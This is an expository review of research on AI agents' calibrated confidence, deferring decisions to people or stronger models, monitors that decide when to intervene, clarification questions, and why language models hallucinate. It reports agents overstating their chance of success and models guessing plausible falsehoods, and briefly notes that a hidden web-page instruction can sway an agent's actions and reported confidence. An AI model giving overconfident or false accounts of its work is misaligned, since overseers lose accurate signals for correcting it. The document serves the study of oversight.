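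Something similar happened on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The agent was too cautious at the start and much too confident at the end, when a warning would have mattered most. Only two of the 15 runs that reached step 6 succeeded. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 4% to 38%, so the forecast of 45% was too high even allowing for the small sample. Correcting the forecasts with one rule for all steps reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but it widened the gap between the forecast and the success rate at step 6 from 32 to 41 percentage points.

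On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's were too high by 30 points at first and by 83 at the end. Gemini's overconfidence on HotpotQA also grew, from 25 points to 61, although only 13 checkpoints came that late. All four models were overconfident late in the task, while early errors went in both directions. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the gap at each step with its sign, so that an overseer can see whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

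### Why good steps do not guarantee a good run

An overseer might instead ask for confidence in each step and multiply the figures, but the product can be far from the true chance of success if mistakes aren't independent. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. With independent mistakes, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In 100 runs there will be 100 mistakes, five at each step. They could all fall in the same five runs, so that 95 succeed, or one could fall in each run, so that none does. An agent that reports 95% at every step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

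Lin and colleagues prove the point with a two-step task and a coin. In one version, both steps succeed when the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each, and multiplying gives 25%. The true rate is 50%. In the other version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. For any two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact rate is

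$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, which is 1 in the first version and −1 in the second.

For longer tasks the team derived a limit on how far the product of the steps' true success rates can be from the share of runs with no mistake. The limit is the sum, over every step after the first, of the difference between how often the step goes right overall and how often it goes right in runs with no earlier mistake. In Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs, the product for the first 20 steps was 49%, while 62% of runs had made no wrong move. The error of 13 points was within the limit of 23. After 50 steps the product was 14% and the true figure 27%, but the limit had grown to 76 points, too loose to be useful.

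Wrong moves on ALFWorld tended to fall in the same runs, so multiplying the true rates gave too low an estimate. Agents' stated confidence often pushes the estimate up. In one version of the chain experiment, multiplying the agent's stated confidence in four maths answers predicted that 84% of chains would succeed. Multiplying its actual accuracy gave 37%, and the true rate was 42%. Almost all of the error came from overconfidence in the single answers, and only five points came from mistakes clustering.

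An overseer also can't infer an agent's confidence in the whole task from its confidence in individual steps, or the reverse. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident about its individual steps throughout, by 31 points near the end, while it was 42 points overconfident about the whole task.

### Where a confidence figure can come from

Asking the agent is the cheapest method and works with any model, but there are others.

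| Source of the figure | Access it needs | Past runs with known results | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | Its text | None | A line of text per step |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each piece of text | None, or some to correct the scale | Very little |
| Internal states | The numbers inside the model | Needed | Very little |
| Features of the whole run | Token probabilities at every step | Needed | Very little |
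| Repeated sampling | Its text | None | Several times the work |

#### Asking the agent

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident in all the results, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Calibration was best when agents were told to look for bugs in their work instead of simply rating it. Forecasts made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This may be because agents reviewing their own work are persuaded by the same reasoning that led them astray, but the finding shows only that more information did not reliably improve their judgement.

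#### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, as it writes. Many improbable tokens in a run may mean that the agent is failing at the task, or only that the text could have been worded well in several ways. The probabilities can be used only if the provider makes them available.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used these probabilities in a more elaborate method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which computes 48 features from the whole run. These include how the probabilities change from one step to the next, how much they fluctuate within a step, their values in the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A simple formula turns a weighted sum of the features into an estimated chance of success. The weights come from past runs with known results, and the team tested the method with 100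 to 400 of these.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, agent's own figure | Calibration error, HTC | AUROC, agent's own figure | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

HTC improves calibration greatly, especially on HLE, but it ranks the HLE runs only slightly better than the agents did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern on HotpotQA when they varied the number of past runs used to correct a forecast. Using 25 runs usually improved calibration and using 200 almost always did, but no number improved the ranking. HTC's gains in ranking on the other two benchmarks suggest that its features add some information. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version of HTC on several benchmarks.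 On GAIA, which it had not seen in training, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared.

#### Internal states

A model computes long lists of numbers at each layer between reading its input and writing its output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict success from these numbers. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests this approach with three small open coding models on three kinds of task: operating a computer through typed commands, querying databases and writing Python functions. One method reads the model's internal numbers at each action, and the other measures how much they change between steps.

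One of the two had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task, between 0.70 and 0.84. HTC, which the team also tested, scored between 0.58 and 0.80, and plain token probabilities between 0.45 and 0.70. The models' internal states therefore contained information about success that their token probabilities did not show. But the tasks had at most ten turns, and only providers can apply the method to closed models, which include most of the strongest ones.

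### A warning in time

A confidence figure is useful only while someone can still act on it. Suppose an agent books 100 business trips. At step 7 of each, it buys a nonrefundable $600 ticket, and 20 of the tickets have the wrong date. One monitor checks the date against the traveller's calendar before step 7 and catches ten of the errors. Another reads the airline's confirmation at step 9 and catches all 20. Neither raises a false alarm. Scored on complete runs, the late monitor would have a perfect AUROC of 1 and the early one 0.75, but only the early one would save money on tickets, $6,000 in all.

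On ALFWorld, the agents' stated confidence gave no useful early warning of mistakes. In runs that contained a mistake, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about a third of the way through, and Llama about a fifth of the way through. Qwen stated 86% confidence in the mistaken step, and Llama 84%. Llama's figure is about the same as its average over all steps, so an overseer watching for a dip in its confidence would not have seen one.

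In about six out of ten runs with one of these mistakes, the agent got back to where it had been before, measured by the length of the remaining plan. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their steps undoing the damage. By the time the trouble showed in the result, it was too late to act on a warning.

The published tests of HTC and the probes do not yet show that these methods would have helped. Both produce one figure from a complete run, and HTC's features include the last step. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same features would work on an unfinished run. This seems plausible, but a model that gives good results after ten turns may give poor ones after three. The forecasts Kaddour and colleagues collected before the task come early enough to allow any response, though an agent can't foresee a tool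 failing halfway through.

The urgency of a warning also depends on whether the agent can undo the mistake, not just on how likely the mistake is. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with emailing the wrong person, which it cannot. If an overseer has limited time, the agent should therefore warn them before it sends the email, even if both mistakes are equally likely.

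### Facts outside the model, or better estimators

One reading of this evidence is that agents cannot yet judge themselves, so flags should rest on facts that someone can check, such as the number of similar cases and the range of their outcomes. All four models were overconfident late in a task, and the Princeton team found that the most accurate agent on GAIA was the worst at telling its successes from its failures. The strongest support for this reading is that a count of earlier runs by step number beat two agents' own forecasts on the longest tasks. Checkable facts are also harder to manipulate. Lin and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can influence both an agent's action and the confidence it reports.

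The other reading is that asking the agent is a poor way to get at what the model has computed, and that better estimators will close the gap. The best evidence for this is that probes found signs of failure in models too small to judge their own work well. The models in the 50-step runs were small too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did only the short task, and it was the only one whose forecasts clearly ranked runs better than the step number did. A stronger model might also do better on long tasks, though Gemini's poor calibration gives no reason to expect accurate figures without correction.

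Better estimators will probably improve the ranking of runs, which would help an overseer decide which ones to check. They are less likely to replace the three flags. A probe can't detect a new cutter or lubricant that nobody has told the agent about, and HTC learns from past runs, so thin evidence and changed conditions can affect it too.

An agent can report both its own estimate and the results of earlier runs, and a disagreement between them is a reason to check the answer. At step 6 on HotpotQA, for example, the flag might read, "I estimate a 45% chance that my answer will be right. Of 15 earlier runs that got this far, two succeeded, which suggests a success rate between 4% and 38%."

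A direct test of the second reading would compare only runs that have reached the same step. The step counter gives all these runs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. If HTC or a probe scored well above that at step 10 of a 50-step task, it would give the overseer information that the step count doesn't. Lin and colleagues left HTC out of their experiments because they would have had to rebuild it, and they note that there is not yet a shared collection of long runs from different fields for comparing such methods.

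## Agents that stop to ask or hand over the decision

An agent that flags doubt about its next step can carry on anyway, ask a question and continue with the answer, or hand the decision to a person or another system. The best choice depends on both how confident it is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When handing over is worth the cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs the same whoever makes it. If the agent decides, the expected cost is its chance of error, $p_a$, times the cost of an error, $C$. If it hands over, the expected cost is the price of asking, $c$, which covers the person's time and the delay, plus the person's own expected error cost, $p_h C$. The agent should therefore hand over when

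$$p_a C > c + p_h C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_a > \frac{c}{C} + p_h$$

If an error costs 20, asking costs 1 and the person is wrong 2% of the time, handing over costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 on average. Deciding alone costs more than that once the agent's chance of error exceeds 1.4/20, or 7%. With the same person and the same price of asking, the threshold changes with the stakes:

| Cost of an error | Hand over when the agent's chance of error exceeds |
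|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 2 | 52% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 200 | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | just over 2% |

The error rate above which an agent should hand over a decision falls as errors do more harm, but it never falls below the person's own error rate. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the person 2%, handing over makes things worse even when an error would be ruinous. Asking the person to check the agent's decision can still help, because a mistake then gets through only if both of them miss it.

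The rule also needs an accurate $p_a$. An overconfident agent, like those in the 50-step tasks, will hand over the decision too late or not at all.

### Why the most uncertain case may not be the one to hand over

The rule above assumes the person has the same error rate on every case, but people also find some cases harder than others. The three bakery orders from earlier can illustrate this, using invented failure rates. A failed order costs 20, and asking the head baker a question costs 1.

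| Order | Flag | Fails if the agent decides | Fails if the baker decides | Net saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rye loaf | Thin evidence | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Sourdough | Varying outcomes | 40% | 40% | −1 |
| White loaf, new thermostat | Changed conditions | 50% | 5% | 8 |

The agent should ask the baker about the rye and decide on the sourdough itself, even though it is less sure about the sourdough. The baker has made large loaves elsewhere and knows something about the rye that the agent doesn't. Nobody knows which sourdough batches will fall flat, so asking about them would waste the baker's time. Asking helps most with the white loaf, because the baker can walk over and read the thermometer. If the agent had gone by a confidence figure alone, it would have referred the sourdough to the baker before the rye. A flag that includes the reason for the agent's uncertainty gives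 some idea of whether a person is likely to do better.

Computer scientists call the general method learning to defer. It needs past cases for which someone knows the right answer, the agent's answer and the person's answer. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest average loss, where the loss on each case, in units of the cost of an error, is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if the agent is wrong, else } 0 & \text{when the agent keeps the case} \\ c/C + (1 \text{ if the person is wrong, else } 0) & \text{when it hands the case over}\end{cases}$$

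The best policy under this loss is the cost rule with a separate $p_a$ and $p_h$ for every case. If the agent learns its task at the same time as this policy, training can also make it specialise in the cases people get wrong, because it gains little by improving on cases the person would handle well anyway.

The difficulty is getting suitable data. Most records contain a person's answer only for the cases sent to that person, which are usually the hard ones. A supervisor who errs on 15% of those may err on 2% of the rest, and the record would not show it. Error estimates also apply only to the person they were measured on, so a plant that replaces its night supervisor has to start collecting data again.

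### Robots that ask when several plans remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) described an early and influential way to decide when a robot should ask. In its system, KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's actions from spoken or written instructions. KnowNo narrows the possible next actions to a set that probably contains the right one. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out, and if there are more, it asks a person.

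KnowNo chooses the set by conformal prediction. With 19 calibration tasks and a target of 90%, the procedure is as follows.

1. Someone collects 19 tasks of the kind the robot will face and marks the right option in each.
2. The language model gives every option a probability. The score of a task is 1 minus the probability of its right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
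3. Someone sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option whose own score is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.
5. The robot acts if one option survives, and asks if several do.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the cup in the dishwasher. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the blue cup, 0.30 to the red cup, 0.10 to a glass and 0.05 to a bowl. Both cups are above the cutoff of 0.15, so the robot asks which one. If the model had assigned 0.90 to the blue cup, only that cup would have been above the cutoff, and the robot would have picked it up without asking.

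If the new task is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, which is the 18th-lowest old score, so the right option is kept 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but the cut-off is then looser and the agent asks more questions.

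Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on simulated and real robots, using instructions that were ambiguous about details such as position, number and personal preference. They reported that it compared well with other methods in efficiency and autonomy. Conformal prediction keeps the average prediction set as small as it can, which limits the number of questions the robot asks.

The 90% figure is an average over the possible sets of calibration tasks as well as over new tasks, so the rate for any one calibration set can be higher or lower. With 19 calibration tasks, there is about an 8% chance that the cut-off keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. With 199 tasks, the rate will usually be between 86% and 94%.

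The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose the robot asks in 60 tasks out of 100 and acts alone in 40, and the right option is missing from the set in ten. All ten could be among the 40, in which case the robot would be wrong in a quarter of the tasks it does alone, even though the guarantee held exactly.

The method handles thin evidence sensibly. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration tasks, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With fewer, no cut-off can guarantee the target, so the robot keeps every option and always asks.

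Changed conditions are the main weakness, because the rank argument assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. A robot calibrated in a kitchen with brightly coloured cups might move to a laboratory with rows of similar beakers. If the model gives 0.95 to the wrong beaker, only that option remains, and the robot picks up the beaker without asking. The procedure would not detect that the 90% guarantee no longer applied.

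Later researchers have changed whom the agent asks, what it measures and what it tries to predict. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReDAct* that KnowNo's language model has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, and that KnowNo defers only to a person.

### Handing a step to a stronger model

A ReDAct agent uses two language models. At each step, a small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system then computes how uncertain that model was about the words of the action. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large, expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

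The measure that worked best was the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, which the team call perplexity. An action written in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.34, while one with three tokens at 0.99 scores 0.01. The team measured the action rather than the reasoning before it because the action gave a better signal. On 2,411 steps that another model had labelled right or wrong, the AUROC was 0.68 for the action and 0.62 for the reasoning.

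Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold that would have led to about five calls to the large model per task in 100 practice tasks, rather than setting it by weighing costs. In the real test the number was closer to four, because a good decision by the large model also makes the small model less uncertain afterwards.

On 400 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated house from the 50-step experiments, the results for one pair of models were:

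| System | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, handing random steps to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, handing uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The mixed system matched the large model while calling it about 15% as often, at roughly a third of the price. But most of the gain came from having a better model take a few steps, whichever they were, since choosing the steps at random gave about 70% of it. Using the uncertainty signal to choose them added less than four points, and the random result has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. On MiniGrid, a maze with a locked door, the mixed system reached 95.0%, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

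The small model also asked for help late, calling the large model more often towards the end of ALFWorld tasks. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that it grows more uncertain as a bad run continues. Warnings came late in the previous experiments too, but here the help still arrived in time for some tasks.

ReDAct makes an agent cheaper to run without involving a person. That is fine for household chores in a simulator, but it gives an overseer no control, and a large model that reads the same incomplete maintenance log will lack the same information.

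### Predicting a failure and preventing one

Lin and colleagues argue that an overseer should mainly consider whether stepping in now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the run is to fail. Intervening may not save a failing run, and it can spoil one that would have succeeded.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the difference using 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The runs took place in ALFWorld, in a simulated shop, and in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate imitation phone apps. The researchers then restarted each run from every step except its last, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. They tested four kinds of message: the agent's own reflection on its progress, a critic's comments, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice drawn from notes on earlier failures. This produced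 about 82,000 alternative endings.

Signals based on token probabilities and on the model's judgement of its own steps distinguished failing runs from successful ones moderately well, with AUROCs up to 0.73 on AppWorld, but were much worse at showing where to step in. The signals that best detected failing runs were not the ones that best located the steps where a message helped, and on Qwen the two rankings tended to be opposite. The best signal for locating those steps was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its step was right. This signal was among the weakest at detecting failing runs on Gemma, and its ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with how much a message at each step helped.

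This may be because the mistake and the opportunity to fix it come at different times. In runs that could still succeed, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, but a message helped most in the middle. A message also helped less at a step the judge had marked wrong than at one marked right.

Intervening also did harm. On AppWorld, a message at a random step of a successful run lowered the completion rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message. Some of this is ordinary variation, because replaying a run from the middle without any message can also change how it ends. For the overseer the result is the same. If $P$ is the share of flagged runs that would have failed, $r$ the chance that stepping in rescues one of those, and $d$ the chance that it ruins a good run, the average gain per intervention is

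$$P\,r - (1-P)\,d$$

Suppose a monitor flags 100 runs, half of which would have failed, and stepping in rescues 20% of those, or ten runs. If stepping in also ruins 14% of the runs that would have succeeded, the overseer loses seven and has a net gain of three. If it ruins 32%, the overseer loses 16 and would have done better without the monitor, although the monitor's predictions are the same in both cases.

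Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS, on the measured endings instead of on failure. It estimates what a message would achieve at each step and intervenes at the best step if the estimate is high enough. The team set the bar so that the monitor would disturb only a limited share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. Here are its results when it could review a finished run and roll it back:

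| Task and model | No intervention | Trigger from ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 76.1% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Simulated shop, Gemma | 66.7% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Simulated shop, Qwen | 62.5% | 63.2% | 67.1% |

VoS also did better than no intervention in all six cases when it had to decide during the run. This setting matters more in practice because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The advantage of VoS is largest in the simulated house and almost disappears for Qwen on AppWorld. But each new benchmark, agent and kind of help needs its own training data, which comes from rerunning the agent thousands of times from the middle of its tasks. This is possible only where a simulator can return to an earlier state.

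All four kinds of help were automatic messages. A person who knows things the agent doesn't might rescue more runs and ruin fewer, but that would need to be measured.

### Learning from the questions an agent asks

An agent outside a simulator sees only the outcome of the choice it made. If it asks for help, it can compare its answers before and after, but if it doesn't ask, it never learns whether help would have mattered. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* around this problem.

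Kiyani and colleagues define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's current answer. In one of their examples, a medical agent confidently declares a patient with Alzheimer's disease healthy. A rule based on the agent's confidence would not make it ask for help, but a clinician could run further tests, so the value of support is high. The researchers want to limit missed support, which is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone among those in which help would have improved the answer. An agent that always asks has no missed support but is useless, so the aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping that share below a chosen limit. They prove that the best policy is again a threshold, with the agent asking whenever the value of support exceeds a fixed level.

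Since nobody knows the value of support in advance, the agent estimates it with a score and adjusts the threshold over time. It always asks when the score is above the threshold. When the score is below, it still asks in a small, randomly chosen fraction of cases to find out what it is missing. Suppose the limit on missed support is 10%, the agent asks at random in 5% of low-scoring cases, and the step size is 0.01. Each helpful question above the threshold then raises the threshold by 0.001, which makes the agent slightly less inclined to ask. Each random question that turns out to have helped lowers the threshold by 0.17, because it represents about 20 similar cases in which the agent did not ask. The increases and decreases balance when missed support is at 10%.

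Unlike a one-time calibration, this does not assume that new cases resemble old ones. If conditions change and the agent starts missing cases, the random questions will reveal the misses and the threshold will fall. However, the correction comes only after the mistakes, and the limit applies to the long run, so a plant's compressor could fail before the threshold adjusts.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and maths problems. In all four, the model asked for help far less often with the method than when it decided for itself, and it missed a similar or smaller share of the cases in which help would have mattered. The method depends on someone judging whether help improved the answer, which is easy in maths. For tasks with no clear answer, they suggest counting any change in the answer as an improvement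 if the helper is reliable, but this would also count a supervisor's wrong correction as help. Their basic version also treats all misses as equally serious and all questions as equally burdensome, so an agent with both trivial and dangerous tasks would need separate limits for each.

### Asking what the user wants

Sometimes the user has information the agent lacks. A programmer who writes "fix the date bug" may know which screen shows the wrong date, and a coding agent that doesn't ask will have to guess.

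*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests whether coding agents ask for missing information, using 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agent gets either the full description, a shortened one with no chance to ask, or a shortened one with a simulated user who knows the full description and can also name the files that need changing. The models almost never asked unless instructed to, and they had trouble telling vague requests from clear ones. The simulated user makes asking look easier than it is, because it answers at once and has all the details, while a real user may be unavailable or may not have considered the question.

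Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume*, used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete descriptions, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, against 61.2% for a single agent, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its result was close to that of agents that had the full descriptions from the start. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. One possible reason for the gain is that an agent writing code tends to fill gaps with plausible guesses so it can finish, while an agent that only looks for gaps has less reason to guess.

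An agent that asks the user a question also has to decide what to ask. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Only the user can resolve the first kind, and asking the user often doesn't help with the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a training method that rewards agents for asking questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, rather than questions that sound fluent or polite.

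Reducing uncertainty is a good guide to which question to ask only if the uncertain things matter about equally. Suppose an agent booking a flight is evenly split between two dates and between a window and an aisle seat. Either question would remove one bit of uncertainty. But a wrong date wastes a $600 ticket, while a wrong seat is a loss of perhaps $10 to the traveller, so guessing loses an average of $300 on the date and $5 on the seat. If answering a question takes $6 worth of the traveller's time, the agent should ask about the date and guess the seat.

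### How often a coding agent asks in practice

These experiments use simulators and simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead covers real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic counted how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification and how often users interrupted it in 500,000 sessions. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it.

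Anthropic also used Claude to classify why agents stopped and why users interrupted them. Agents stopped by themselves most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

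Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more. Newer users let every action go ahead without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% after 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step, but acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain part of the increase in interruptions.

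Anthropic concludes that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty because it asks more than twice as often on harder tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because complex tasks have more steps. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping to ask at each step would ask at least once in 18% of 20-step tasks and 39% of 50-step tasks, which is also more than double. A fair test would compare the rate of questions per step, or show that questions come just before the decisions that go wrong.

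Usage data of this kind can show how often an agent asks, on what kind of task, and how users' habits change. They can't show whether a question was necessary, since nobody saw what the agent would have done without an answer, and they don't record questions it should have asked but didn't. The interruptions to supply context hint at some of these missed questions, because in at least some cases the agent could have asked first. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may influence the figures. The data also cover only one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, where a test can often reveal a mistake in seconds.

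Researchers could better estimate how often an agent's questions are unnecessary if a small random share of users agreed to let the agent continue in a copy of the project while it waited for their answer. If the copy usually ended up the same as the project completed with the user's answer, the questions were mostly unnecessary.

### Too many questions or one irreversible mistake

Unnecessary questions can take up a lot of a user's time. According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked five needless questions an hour and each took a minute to answer, the average user would lose 100 minutes a week. Frequent questions may also make people answer without thinking, which would make the important questions less useful.

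Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test. Even so, agents could probably ask before every irreversible action without interrupting people often.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and is wrong 1% of the time. A reversible mistake costs 20 to undo and an irreversible one costs 2,000. Asking for confirmation costs 1, and the person catches 70% of the mistakes. A confirmation therefore saves an expected 0.01 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.14 for a reversible action and 14 for an irreversible one.

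| Policy | Cost of asking | Expected loss avoided | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask before every action | 1,000 | 251 | −749 |
| Ask before irreversible actions only | 8 | 112 | +104 |

Asking before every action prevents the most mistakes but is still the worst choice. Having a person check only the irreversible actions is worthwhile if that person catches more than about 5% of the mistakes. This policy also doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which gave no useful early warning in the 50-step tasks.

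Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The table supports this, although Anthropic sells the agent and would also benefit from lighter rules. Requiring approval can still be worthwhile for a fixed list of irreversible actions, because the burden is small and the benefit doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure.

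Developers can also make more actions reversible. An agent that saves an email as a draft, moves files to a bin instead of deleting them or books a refundable ticket makes its mistakes easier to undo, so it needs to ask less often. But a sequence of harmless steps can still add up to something that nobody can undo, for example if an agent copies customer records into a folder and later shares the folder.

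Doing nothing can be irreversible too. XMPro's control layer, or any rule that triggers on commands, would miss a decision to leave a worn bearing in place. The maintenance agent should therefore also ask before it decides to wait, at least when a failure would be expensive and the evidence is thin or the pump has changed. It also needs a default in case nobody answers. If nobody answers a question about an email, the draft can stay unsent with little harm, but a pump keeps running while a question about its bearing goes unanswered. The agent should ask early enough to leave time for a repair, and if no reply comes by a set hour, it should call a second person.

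## Language models rewarded for guessing or for saying they do not know

An agent can have good reasons for doubt and still not mention them if its training rewarded answers but not admissions of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models are usually trained this way. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

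### Errors that come from the training text

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Developers then adjust it in post-training to give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, then sorts them by calling "true" every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The two error rates are related by

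$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, respectively, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the middle term is tiny. If the model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

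Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The method also works on a small set of precedents. If 60 of a plant's 400 recorded repairs are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next repair will be of a kind not in the record is about 15%. An agent could report that figure to flag thin evidence, though the estimate assumes that the plant keeps operating as before.

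A model can say "I don't know" instead of passing these errors on to the user. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a mechanism for this that Anthropic found inside one of its models in 2025. A circuit that produced "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. This could happen even when the model lacked the answer. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. A maintenance agent could fail in a similar way if it knew the pump model well but had no record of the fault.

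### Why guessing wins under ordinary marking

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The nine include GPQA (science questions), HLE (expert questions) and SWE-bench (software problems). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades the answers, and "I don't know" can earn some credit, though perhaps less than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

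Accuracy alone can hide a large difference between two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives results for two of its models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong.

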